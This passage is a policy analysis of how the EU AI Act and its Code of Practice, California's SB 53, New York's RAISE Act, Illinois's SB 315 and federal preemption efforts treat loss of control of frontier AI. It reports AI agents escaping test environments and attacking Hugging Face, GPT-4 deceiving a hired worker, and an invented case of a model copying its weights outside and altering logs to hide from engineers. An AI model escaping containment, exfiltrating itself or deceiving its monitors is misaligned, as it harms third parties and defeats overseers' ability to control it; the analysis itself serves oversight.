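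The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents providers and he describes the requests from experience. He writes that the office's approach had been "very cooperative" before August, but that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

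Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the office had sent safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included Chinese companies, so the office did not limit itself to signatories. It also sent guidance on how outside testing should work. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq.

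In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed similar cases. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their advanced models under control" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

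On 9 October the European Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel, which advises the AI Office, to discuss what it described as "incidents of loss of control". Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen spoke there about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. The panel met again in Brussels on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

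Five days after the special meeting, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered the documents insufficient. One subject of the requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

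The office sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires. But she said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Code's deadlines cannot solve that problem, because they start only when a company becomes aware of an incident.

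Several news outlets called the October requests an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious in November, saying that information requests come first and that the Commission could open investigations later. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted in October that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

Virkkunen has not always described the problem as one of control. According to cash.ch, she said the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and named biological weapons and terrorists as future dangers. The agents' attacks were cyberattacks, which fits her description, but a regulator who treated them only as a cybersecurity problem might ask for better firewalls without investigating why the model had attacked anyone.

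### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The incidents exposed a problem with the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, the Act is weakest at the stage where loss of control may be most likely to appear first, because companies often test unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

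A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, according to Punto Informatico. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hardwareluxx adds that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. A company could respond that it never chose to test under such conditions and that the model escaped into them.

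Article 55 supports the Commission's reading because it requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The lawyers can reply that the duty falls on providers of models that are, or will be, on the EU market, and that a model that never leaves the laboratory has no provider in that sense. The Commission's reading seems reasonable for a model that has escaped and attacked somebody, but it gives officials much less power to insist on better containment beforehand, when containment would do the most good.

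Signatories agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, which is more than the lawyers' reading of the Act requires. But the Commission imposes fines for breaches of the Act, so if the Act does not apply to testing, the Commission cannot fine a company for breaking that commitment.

### Whether self-set thresholds are too weak

The code is open to doubt because companies choose whether to sign it and set their own thresholds. A company under pressure from a competitor has an obvious reason to set its thresholds just above whatever its next model can do. According to TVN24, Virkkunen told reporters that competition could lead companies to release products they had not tested enough. The public would find it hard to notice a threshold set this way, because companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, with sensitive material removed,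 and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The main reply is that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. Governments agreed in Seoul to identify them but dropped the plan before the Paris summit. Researchers still disagree about how well laboratory tests for deception or self-replication predict behaviour in real use, and a fixed number in a law could be out of date before it applied. The Code at least requires its signatories to choose a threshold, defend it in writing and keep up with the best available methods. They also accept the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, which gives officials a basis for rejecting a threshold justified by a lack of evidence.

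Calling the whole arrangement voluntary is also misleading. Companies must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign the Code, and the Commission can test their models and order changes in either case. In the United States, CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees.

The reply is convincing about the system's design but offers little evidence of how well it works in practice. The system depends on officials who can recognise from a long technical report that a tier is too high or a test too easy. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They have to oversee about ten of the most advanced developers, each with far more engineers. Virkkunen has also said that the models are becoming harder to evaluate. The office can hire outside experts and has appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler, but it has not yet publicly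 rejected a company's risk threshold for loss of control.

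## How California, New York and Illinois wrote the risk into law

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order. The act put loss of control of AI into state law, with reporting duties and fines. New York adopted California's definitions almost word for word in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. All three laws require large developers to disclose how they manage the risk and to report certain incidents, but none sets a standard of control that models must meet.

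State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report shaped much of SB 53.

### Where SB 53 names the risk

California's SB 53 opens with findings that include loss of control as an example of a catastrophic risk, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks (reprinted in the AGORA archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Like the recitals of the EU AI Act, these findings create no duties. The law's duties depend on two definitions, each with its own wording on loss of control.

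A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
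- evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping with a weapon is a misuse risk, and "evading control" is another name for loss of control. An unsupervised attack could be either, depending on whether a person told the model to carry it out.

The words "or user" broaden the definition. A model could meet it by escaping its customer's control, even if its developer could still switch it off. The EU's Code of Practice leaves unclear whether such a case counts.

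The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also doesn't count a fall in share value as damage, so if a developer lost $2 billion in market value after news of a runaway model, that loss would not count toward the threshold.

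A "critical safety incident" is an event that a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised changes or copying, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

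The threshold for a loss-of-control incident is much lower than for a catastrophic risk because one injury is enough, though property damage alone is not. An agent that ignored its operators and broke someone's arm would count, but one that ignored them and destroyed $900 million of equipment probably would not, unless it had also deceived its developer.

Deception is the only one of the four that a developer may have to report before anyone has suffered harm, so it is the most likely to give the state an early warning. The clause excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, which is where much of the evidence on deceptive models comes from. The exclusion is sensible because careful testers would otherwise have to report their own successful experiments. The condition about increased risk is harder to apply, because the company has to judge how much more dangerous its model now looks.

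SB 53 does not define "control" or "loss of control". The word "evading" suggests active loss of control, in which the model works against oversight. The incident clause might also cover passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing the model. Suppose a hospital lets a model set drug doses, its staff gradually stop checking them, and a patient falls ill. A court could find that the hospital had lost control of the model, or that it had given up control it could have taken back at any time.

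### What developers have to do

The duties come in two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its unreleased weights. Another is the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

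A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They can include this in the system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

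Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, so the public learns about internal use mainly from the framework.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Members of the public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised summary every year.

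The law protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about each complaint. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

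Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue must report its incidents, but it faces no penalty under that section if it doesn't. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be €15 million or more.

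### Disclosure without a standard of control

SB 53 requires companies to disclose their safety practices and holds them to what they wrote. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The bill does not require a test for deception, set a minimum reliability for a shutdown command or specify a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back.

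Each company therefore chooses the only level of control that binds it. Suppose one developer promises not to use a model internally until it has passed a demanding test for hiding its actions, while another promises only to check a sample of its model's activity weekly. Both comply if they keep their promises. If the first developer skips its test once, it faces a fine, even though its model may be under much better control than the other's.

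This could encourage companies to promise little. Publishing the frameworks discourages this, because journalists, customers and other developers can compare them and ask why one company promises so little. A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes a justification, which California officials have no power under this law to reject as inadequate. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice go further by promising to hold back or restrict a model if they judge its risks unacceptable.

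SB 53 goes further than Biden's order, which did not require companies to publish anything. It also lets officials punish a developer that misleads the public, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

### A runaway model and $20 million in damage

The definitions leave out a lot, as an invented case shows. A developer with $2 billion in revenue is testing an unreleased frontier model's programming skills on an isolated computer system. The model finds a flaw in the system, copies its weights to a rented server outside and keeps working from there. Over a weekend it disrupts the software of several companies, which together lose $20 million. No one is injured, and engineers shut the copy down on Monday.

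Most people would call this a loss of control, though the damage is one-fiftieth of the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The model could still pose such a risk, because the definition concerns what could foreseeably happen next time. The escape might well convince the developer that a billion-dollar incident is possible. The developer would then have to handle the model as its framework prescribes, and its next confidential summary to the state would cover any assessment it made of the risk from internal use.

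Whether it must report the escape within 15 days depends on the four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | Does the case qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised copying of weights | No, because it caused no death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Probably not, because the damage was far below $1 billion |
| Loss of control | No, because it caused no death or injury |
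| Deception of the developer | Only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The second answer is somewhat uncertain. On the more natural reading, a catastrophic risk materialises only when the catastrophe happens. But a lawyer could argue that the model already posed a catastrophic risk, that the risk materialised when the model escaped, and that the $20 million is the resulting harm.

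The last answer depends on whether the model used deception during its escape. A model can exploit a software flaw without deceiving anyone. But if it also altered its activity logs so that engineers saw nothing unusual, it would have used deception to subvert monitoring. The exception for tests would not apply, because this test was about programming. The escape and the attacks would then be good evidence of increased catastrophic risk, and the company would have to report the incident.

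If the model used no deception, the developer could probably leave the whole episode out of its incident reports to California. The law's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident slightly differently and includes property damage from copied weights, so the case would qualify there. But that definition mainly helps decide which employees the law protects, and it doesn't require the company to report anything.

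New York and Illinois would reach the same result because they use the same four kinds of incident. If the runaway model had injured even one person, all three states would require a report. Signatories of the EU's Code would have to report the case within five days. Reporting under the federal guidance of October 2026 would be voluntary.

### How the bill changed between July and September 2025

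The invented case would have been reportable under the bill as it stood in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described that version in an earlier analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), together with amendments that Wiener had agreed to make. The final text differs in several ways that matter for loss of control:

| | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
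| Unauthorised copying of weights | Always an incident | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | An incident if it causes death, injury or property damage | An incident only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception outside a suitable test | Always an incident | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarised to the state in confidence |
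| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 (agreed amendment) | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Developer discloses whether it has it (agreed amendment) | Not mentioned |

The escape would have met two of the four definitions outright in July, as a copying of weights and as a loss of control that damaged property, but neither of those two by September. The committee said the changes were meant to address the concerns of the bill's opponents and limited certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". That is not quite accurate for loss of control, since $20 million in damage is also harm.

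By contrast, lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 made the definition cover more possible disasters, though it makes no difference for incidents without casualties.

The most surprising cut from SB 53 is the passage on shutting models down. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a dangerous model down completely. In July 2025 Wiener agreed that SB 53 should only make them disclose whether they could, and the enacted law omits the subject. The ability to stop a system is part of almost every definition of control, and companies could disclose whether they have it with very little effort. The committee did not include this removal in its list of significant changes.

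### What came from the experts' report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. It published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The legislature cites the report in the law's findings, and both of the committee's analyses quote it at length.

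The rules on internal use have the clearest link to loss of control. The group warned that sufficiently capable systems might develop deceptive behaviour, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms designed to ensure their safety", and concluded that oversight had to cover internal testing as well as a model's behaviour after release. SB 53 uses almost the same phrase about circumventing oversight in its list of what a framework must cover. That passage is probably the law's most useful for catching a loss of control early, because it applies before the public has access to the model.

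The incident system also follows the group's advice to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. The group suggested that whistleblower protection might cover dangerous conduct that breaks no existing law, and SB 53 protects employees who warn of a catastrophic danger even if their employer has done nothing illegal. The exclusion for information available elsewhere fits the group's advice to concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger beyond what older technology such as search engines already poses.

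Legislators did not follow all of the advice. The group called outside assessment of risks "essential", but the final bill dropped audits and only requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties. The group also thought thresholds based on a developer's size were "generally undesirable", because a small company can build a dangerous model. It preferred to use computing power as a first filter. SB 53 uses computing power as a firm threshold and adds a revenue threshold. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

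### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed only because legislators had agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed the amended version, which closely follows SB 53.

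Illinois based its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on the California and New York laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as signed | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, including from a model evading control | Harm through large-scale weapons or crimes committed by AI | Copied from California | Copied from California |
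| Trigger for an incident report | Four kinds of incident, including loss of control that causes death or injury | Safety incidents | Copied from California | Copied from California |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Main duty on large developers | Publish and follow a framework | Have a safety framework | Publish and follow a framework, described "in detail" | Publish and follow a framework |
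| Independent audit | None | In an early print of the bill | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | Replaced in the amended act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

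The original New York act used a different test for coverage, requiring computing costs of more than $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). A model covered by California's law could therefore have fallen outside New York's if its training had cost $100 million or less. News From The States described the harm in the 2025 bill as coming from large-scale weapons or from AI committing criminal acts. That would include losses of control only if the model did something criminal.

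The amended act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's exact wording on "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", loss of control and deceptive techniques. Legislators also copied much of the surrounding text, including findings on AI's promise for "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a more pressing need in California than in New York.

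New York's legislators made one cut that bears on loss of control. California's findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of catastrophic risks, and New York's version of the sentence omits the examples. By the test used for federal and international texts, New York deleted the phrase from its reasons and kept it in its definitions. The definitions create the duties, so the cut doesn't change what companies have to do. At most, it gives a judge less evidence of how seriously the legislators took the risk.

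New York also changed the reporting deadline and who receives the reports. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has, compared with a little over two weeks in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That office may be able to clarify what counts as a loss of control without waiting for the legislature.

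Large developers must pay for the New York office and file a statement with it listing their main owners. Unlike the California and Illinois laws, New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version passed by one chamber, contains the same three phrases. It has no findings, although an earlier Illinois bill copied several of California's. It requires companies to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

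The main addition is the yearly audit, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* calls the first of its kind. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, though perhaps only on the company's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

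The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the rule that it must follow its own framework. This is useful because outsiders otherwise have little way of telling whether a company does what it has promised. Illinois restored the kind of check that California had dropped. But like California, it left the content of the framework to the company, so an auditor could find full compliance with a framework that contains almost nothing about keeping a model under control.

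### Do the laws catch early failures?

The working group noted that other industries learn from reports of near misses and equipment faults as well as from disasters. The state laws do poorly by that measure because every kind of incident except deception requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Reports of a model escaping and doing limited damage would help officials prevent something worse.

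High thresholds keep officials from being overwhelmed by trivial reports. In July the committee's staff wrote approvingly that only "the most dire situations" would meet the definition of catastrophic risk. A high threshold makes sense there, because that definition leads to elaborate assessments. The argument is weaker for incident reports, which need only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The July wording did have a flaw. It set no minimum for property damage, so an agent that escaped its controls and wasted $50 might have qualified. Legislators could have fixed that with a minimum of, say, $1 million, but they removed property damage from the clause instead.

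Industry groups also complained that the law was too narrow. In a joint letter quoted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to its focus on large companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that smaller ones can build powerful models. The law requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue, so the groups overstated the problem, but they were right that it would not cover a capable model trained with less computing power.

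### Speculative harms and repeated paperwork

Other critics thought the evidence was too weak to justify any regulation. The committee's staff acknowledged that widespread harm from loss of control was among the "less-established" risks and that experts disagreed considerably about it. The staff's examples came from tests and experiments. In one, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight so that a hired worker would solve a puzzle meant to block bots.

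Their answer came from the International AI Safety Report, which describes a dilemma: safeguards based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. SB 53 handles that dilemma better than a stricter law would. Officials will have some record of how loss of control developed if it turns out to be a serious problem, and California will have collected some documents it did not need if the problem turns out to be minor. The objection also became weaker in 2026, when AI agents escaped from real test systems.

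The industry groups made more specific complaints about paperwork. They called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive, considered quarterly summaries too frequent, and wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it. The law addresses some of these complaints. The fine depends on how serious the violation is, companies can propose a different schedule for the summaries, and they can amend an incident report as they learn more. A 60-day right to correct mistakes may be reasonable for an incomplete transparency report, but for incident reports it would in effect have extended a 15-day deadline to 75 days.

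Anthropic supported SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without a law these companies might be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. A company that already does what a law requires has less to lose from it, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence about the burden on others. Its argument about competition is still sound, because a company can drop a voluntary framework as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

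After a serious incident, a developer covered by all three state laws would have to notify one office in California, one in New York and two in Illinois, under two deadlines. But because the laws share definitions, it would have to decide only once whether the event qualifies, and it could send much the same short statement to each office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have in effect created a national standard, since developers of advanced models operate in these states and nationwide.

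All three states also let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if state officials have designated the federal standard as equivalent or stricter. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require comparable audits. Officials can designate guidance documents as well as laws, so a voluntary federal document could in principle qualify. A developer that declared it would follow such a document would then break state law if it didn't.

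## Federal attempts to displace state frontier laws

In California, New York and Illinois, the duty to report a loss of control depends on state statutes, which federal law can displace, or "preempt". Between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, Trump, members of Congress and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) all tried to preempt state law. By early December 2026, they had not displaced any of the three frontier laws.

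| Attempt | Target | Frontier law named? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill, 2025 | State AI laws, for 10 years | None was in force yet | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | "Onerous" state AI laws | No, only Colorado's discrimination law | No frontier law displaced |
| White House framework, March 2026 | State AI laws in general | Not in press and law-firm accounts | Congress has not enacted it |
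| FTC proposed statement, July 2026 | Laws that make companies alter AI output | No, only Colorado's law | No state law displaced |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State duties on catastrophic risk | Yes, in a sponsor's summary | In committee, with one sponsor rewriting it |

### Why an executive order is not enough

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can write the override into a statute, or a court can infer it, for example when a company could not obey both laws. A federal agency's regulations can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make them. An executive order cannot override state law, because state officials do not work for the president.

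Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said a president "cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop" (Hendrix, 2025, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*). The law firm ZwillGen (2025) likewise told clients that state AI laws remained enforceable unless a court or Congress acted. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, is more sympathetic to preemption but also described Congress as the place "where preemption authority ultimately lies" (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*).

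A president can still make it harder for a state to keep a law. He can have the Justice Department sue, withhold federal money where the law allows it, and press state legislators to change course. Trump's administration tried or threatened all three.

### The moratorium votes of 2025

Congress, which has the power to override state law, made the first attempt. The 2025 budget bill included a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act had yet become law, and a moratorium this broad would probably have stopped both.

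House Republicans then considered putting a moratorium in the annual defence bill. SB 53 was law by then, so the moratorium would have threatened an existing duty to report loss of control. The attempt failed, and Manatt's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) describes this as the second time Congress rejected the idea.

A senator who wanted a national standard could still have objected to a ten-year ban with no federal rules to replace the state ones, so the 99 to 1 vote doesn't show that 99 senators supported state rules on frontier models.

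### Executive Order 14365

Trump then turned to executive action. According to Hendrix, the draft order his staff circulated in November 2025 criticised recent laws in California and Colorado and blamed them on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". The California law was probably SB 53, which Newsom had signed seven weeks earlier, because "fear-based" mainly fits a law about catastrophic risk.

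The order Trump signed on 11 December, as printed in the Federal Register, names only one state law, Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems. Trump argued that such a law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. He also complained of 50 different sets of rules and of states regulating beyond their borders. The order does not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control.

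The order could still affect frontier laws. Trump told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The task force could argue that a law interferes with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

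The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any law that forces companies to disclose or report information in a way that violates the Constitution, such as its protection of free speech. This requirement was the more serious threat to SB 53, which mostly imposes disclosure duties. A developer might argue that the state cannot make it publish its views on how dangerous its models are. That argument would be weaker against incident reports, which are short, factual and confidential.

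States on the list would lose federal broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Trump also asked agencies to consider making other grants conditional on a state agreeing not to enforce its AI law while it received the money. A state that accepted would keep the loss-of-control wording in its law, but companies could ignore it during that period.

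The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have directly displaced the incident reports that states require. But the commission's deadline depended on when the Commerce list was published, and its authority over AI models is doubtful because Congress created it to regulate communications.

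The Justice Department sued over Colorado's law. But near the end of November 2026, it was still unclear whether the task force's work would lead to a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threats did not deter New York and Illinois, which both finished their frontier laws after Trump signed the order.

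### The March framework and the FTC's statement

Trump had also asked his advisers to recommend legislation. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework that called on Congress to adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) describes it as a request to displace much of the state-by-state approach. Neither Jones Walker nor Broadband Breakfast mentions a frontier law among the framework's targets. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection". It had no legal force, and Congress had not enacted it by December.

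On 1 July, more than three months after Trump's deadline, the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly distort their systems' output for ideological ends. The commissioners argued that such distortion could break the federal ban on deceptive business practices, and that a state law requiring it would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". They gave Colorado's law as their example.

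The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the commission had no power to preempt state laws that Congress had left in place, and that judging which AI output is accurate would violate free speech. EPIC made the same objection about preemption. A policy statement mainly sets out how an agency interprets a law, and a court could interpret it differently.

Even if the FTC's theory is right, it would hardly affect the frontier laws, because publishing safety plans and reporting incidents do not change what a model tells its users. For example, a company can report that its agent escaped from a test environment without altering the agent's answers.

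### Utah and Colorado

Federal officials had more success influencing state politicians than changing the law. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which covered models above the computing threshold in California's law and put its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. Companies with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan, and whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue.

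On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, and it was in tension with Executive Order 14365, in which Trump had told his advisers not to propose preempting state child safety laws.

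Fiefia still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the vote. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that he withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it in the next session.

Colorado faced lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI over a statute it passed in 2024. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed, but how much is unclear because legislators may have had their own reasons for wanting a lighter law.

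Colorado's rewrite of its law did not end the dispute, since the FTC's July proposal was aimed at the revised version, according to PPC Land (2026). The rewrite removed no loss-of-control duty, because the law was about discrimination. The failure of Utah's bill mattered more for frontier policy, because Utah might otherwise have become the fourth state, and the first with a Republican legislature, to require incident reports from frontier developers.

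### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). States could still have regulated how people used the models. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against other state laws.

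The sponsors then split up the draft and introduced its rules on frontier models on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the three state laws. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate companies that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

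The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 was already in force and that the state would lose only the power to add to it. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that her office also said the bill would federalise the three laws.

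The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have kept the risk of losing control of AI in law. It copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including a model "evading control" of its developer or user. It also lists "loss of control" and the unauthorised copying of a model's weights as critical safety incidents, without requiring that anyone die or be injured. A developer would therefore have to report a model that copied itself to an outside server even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws usually do not require.

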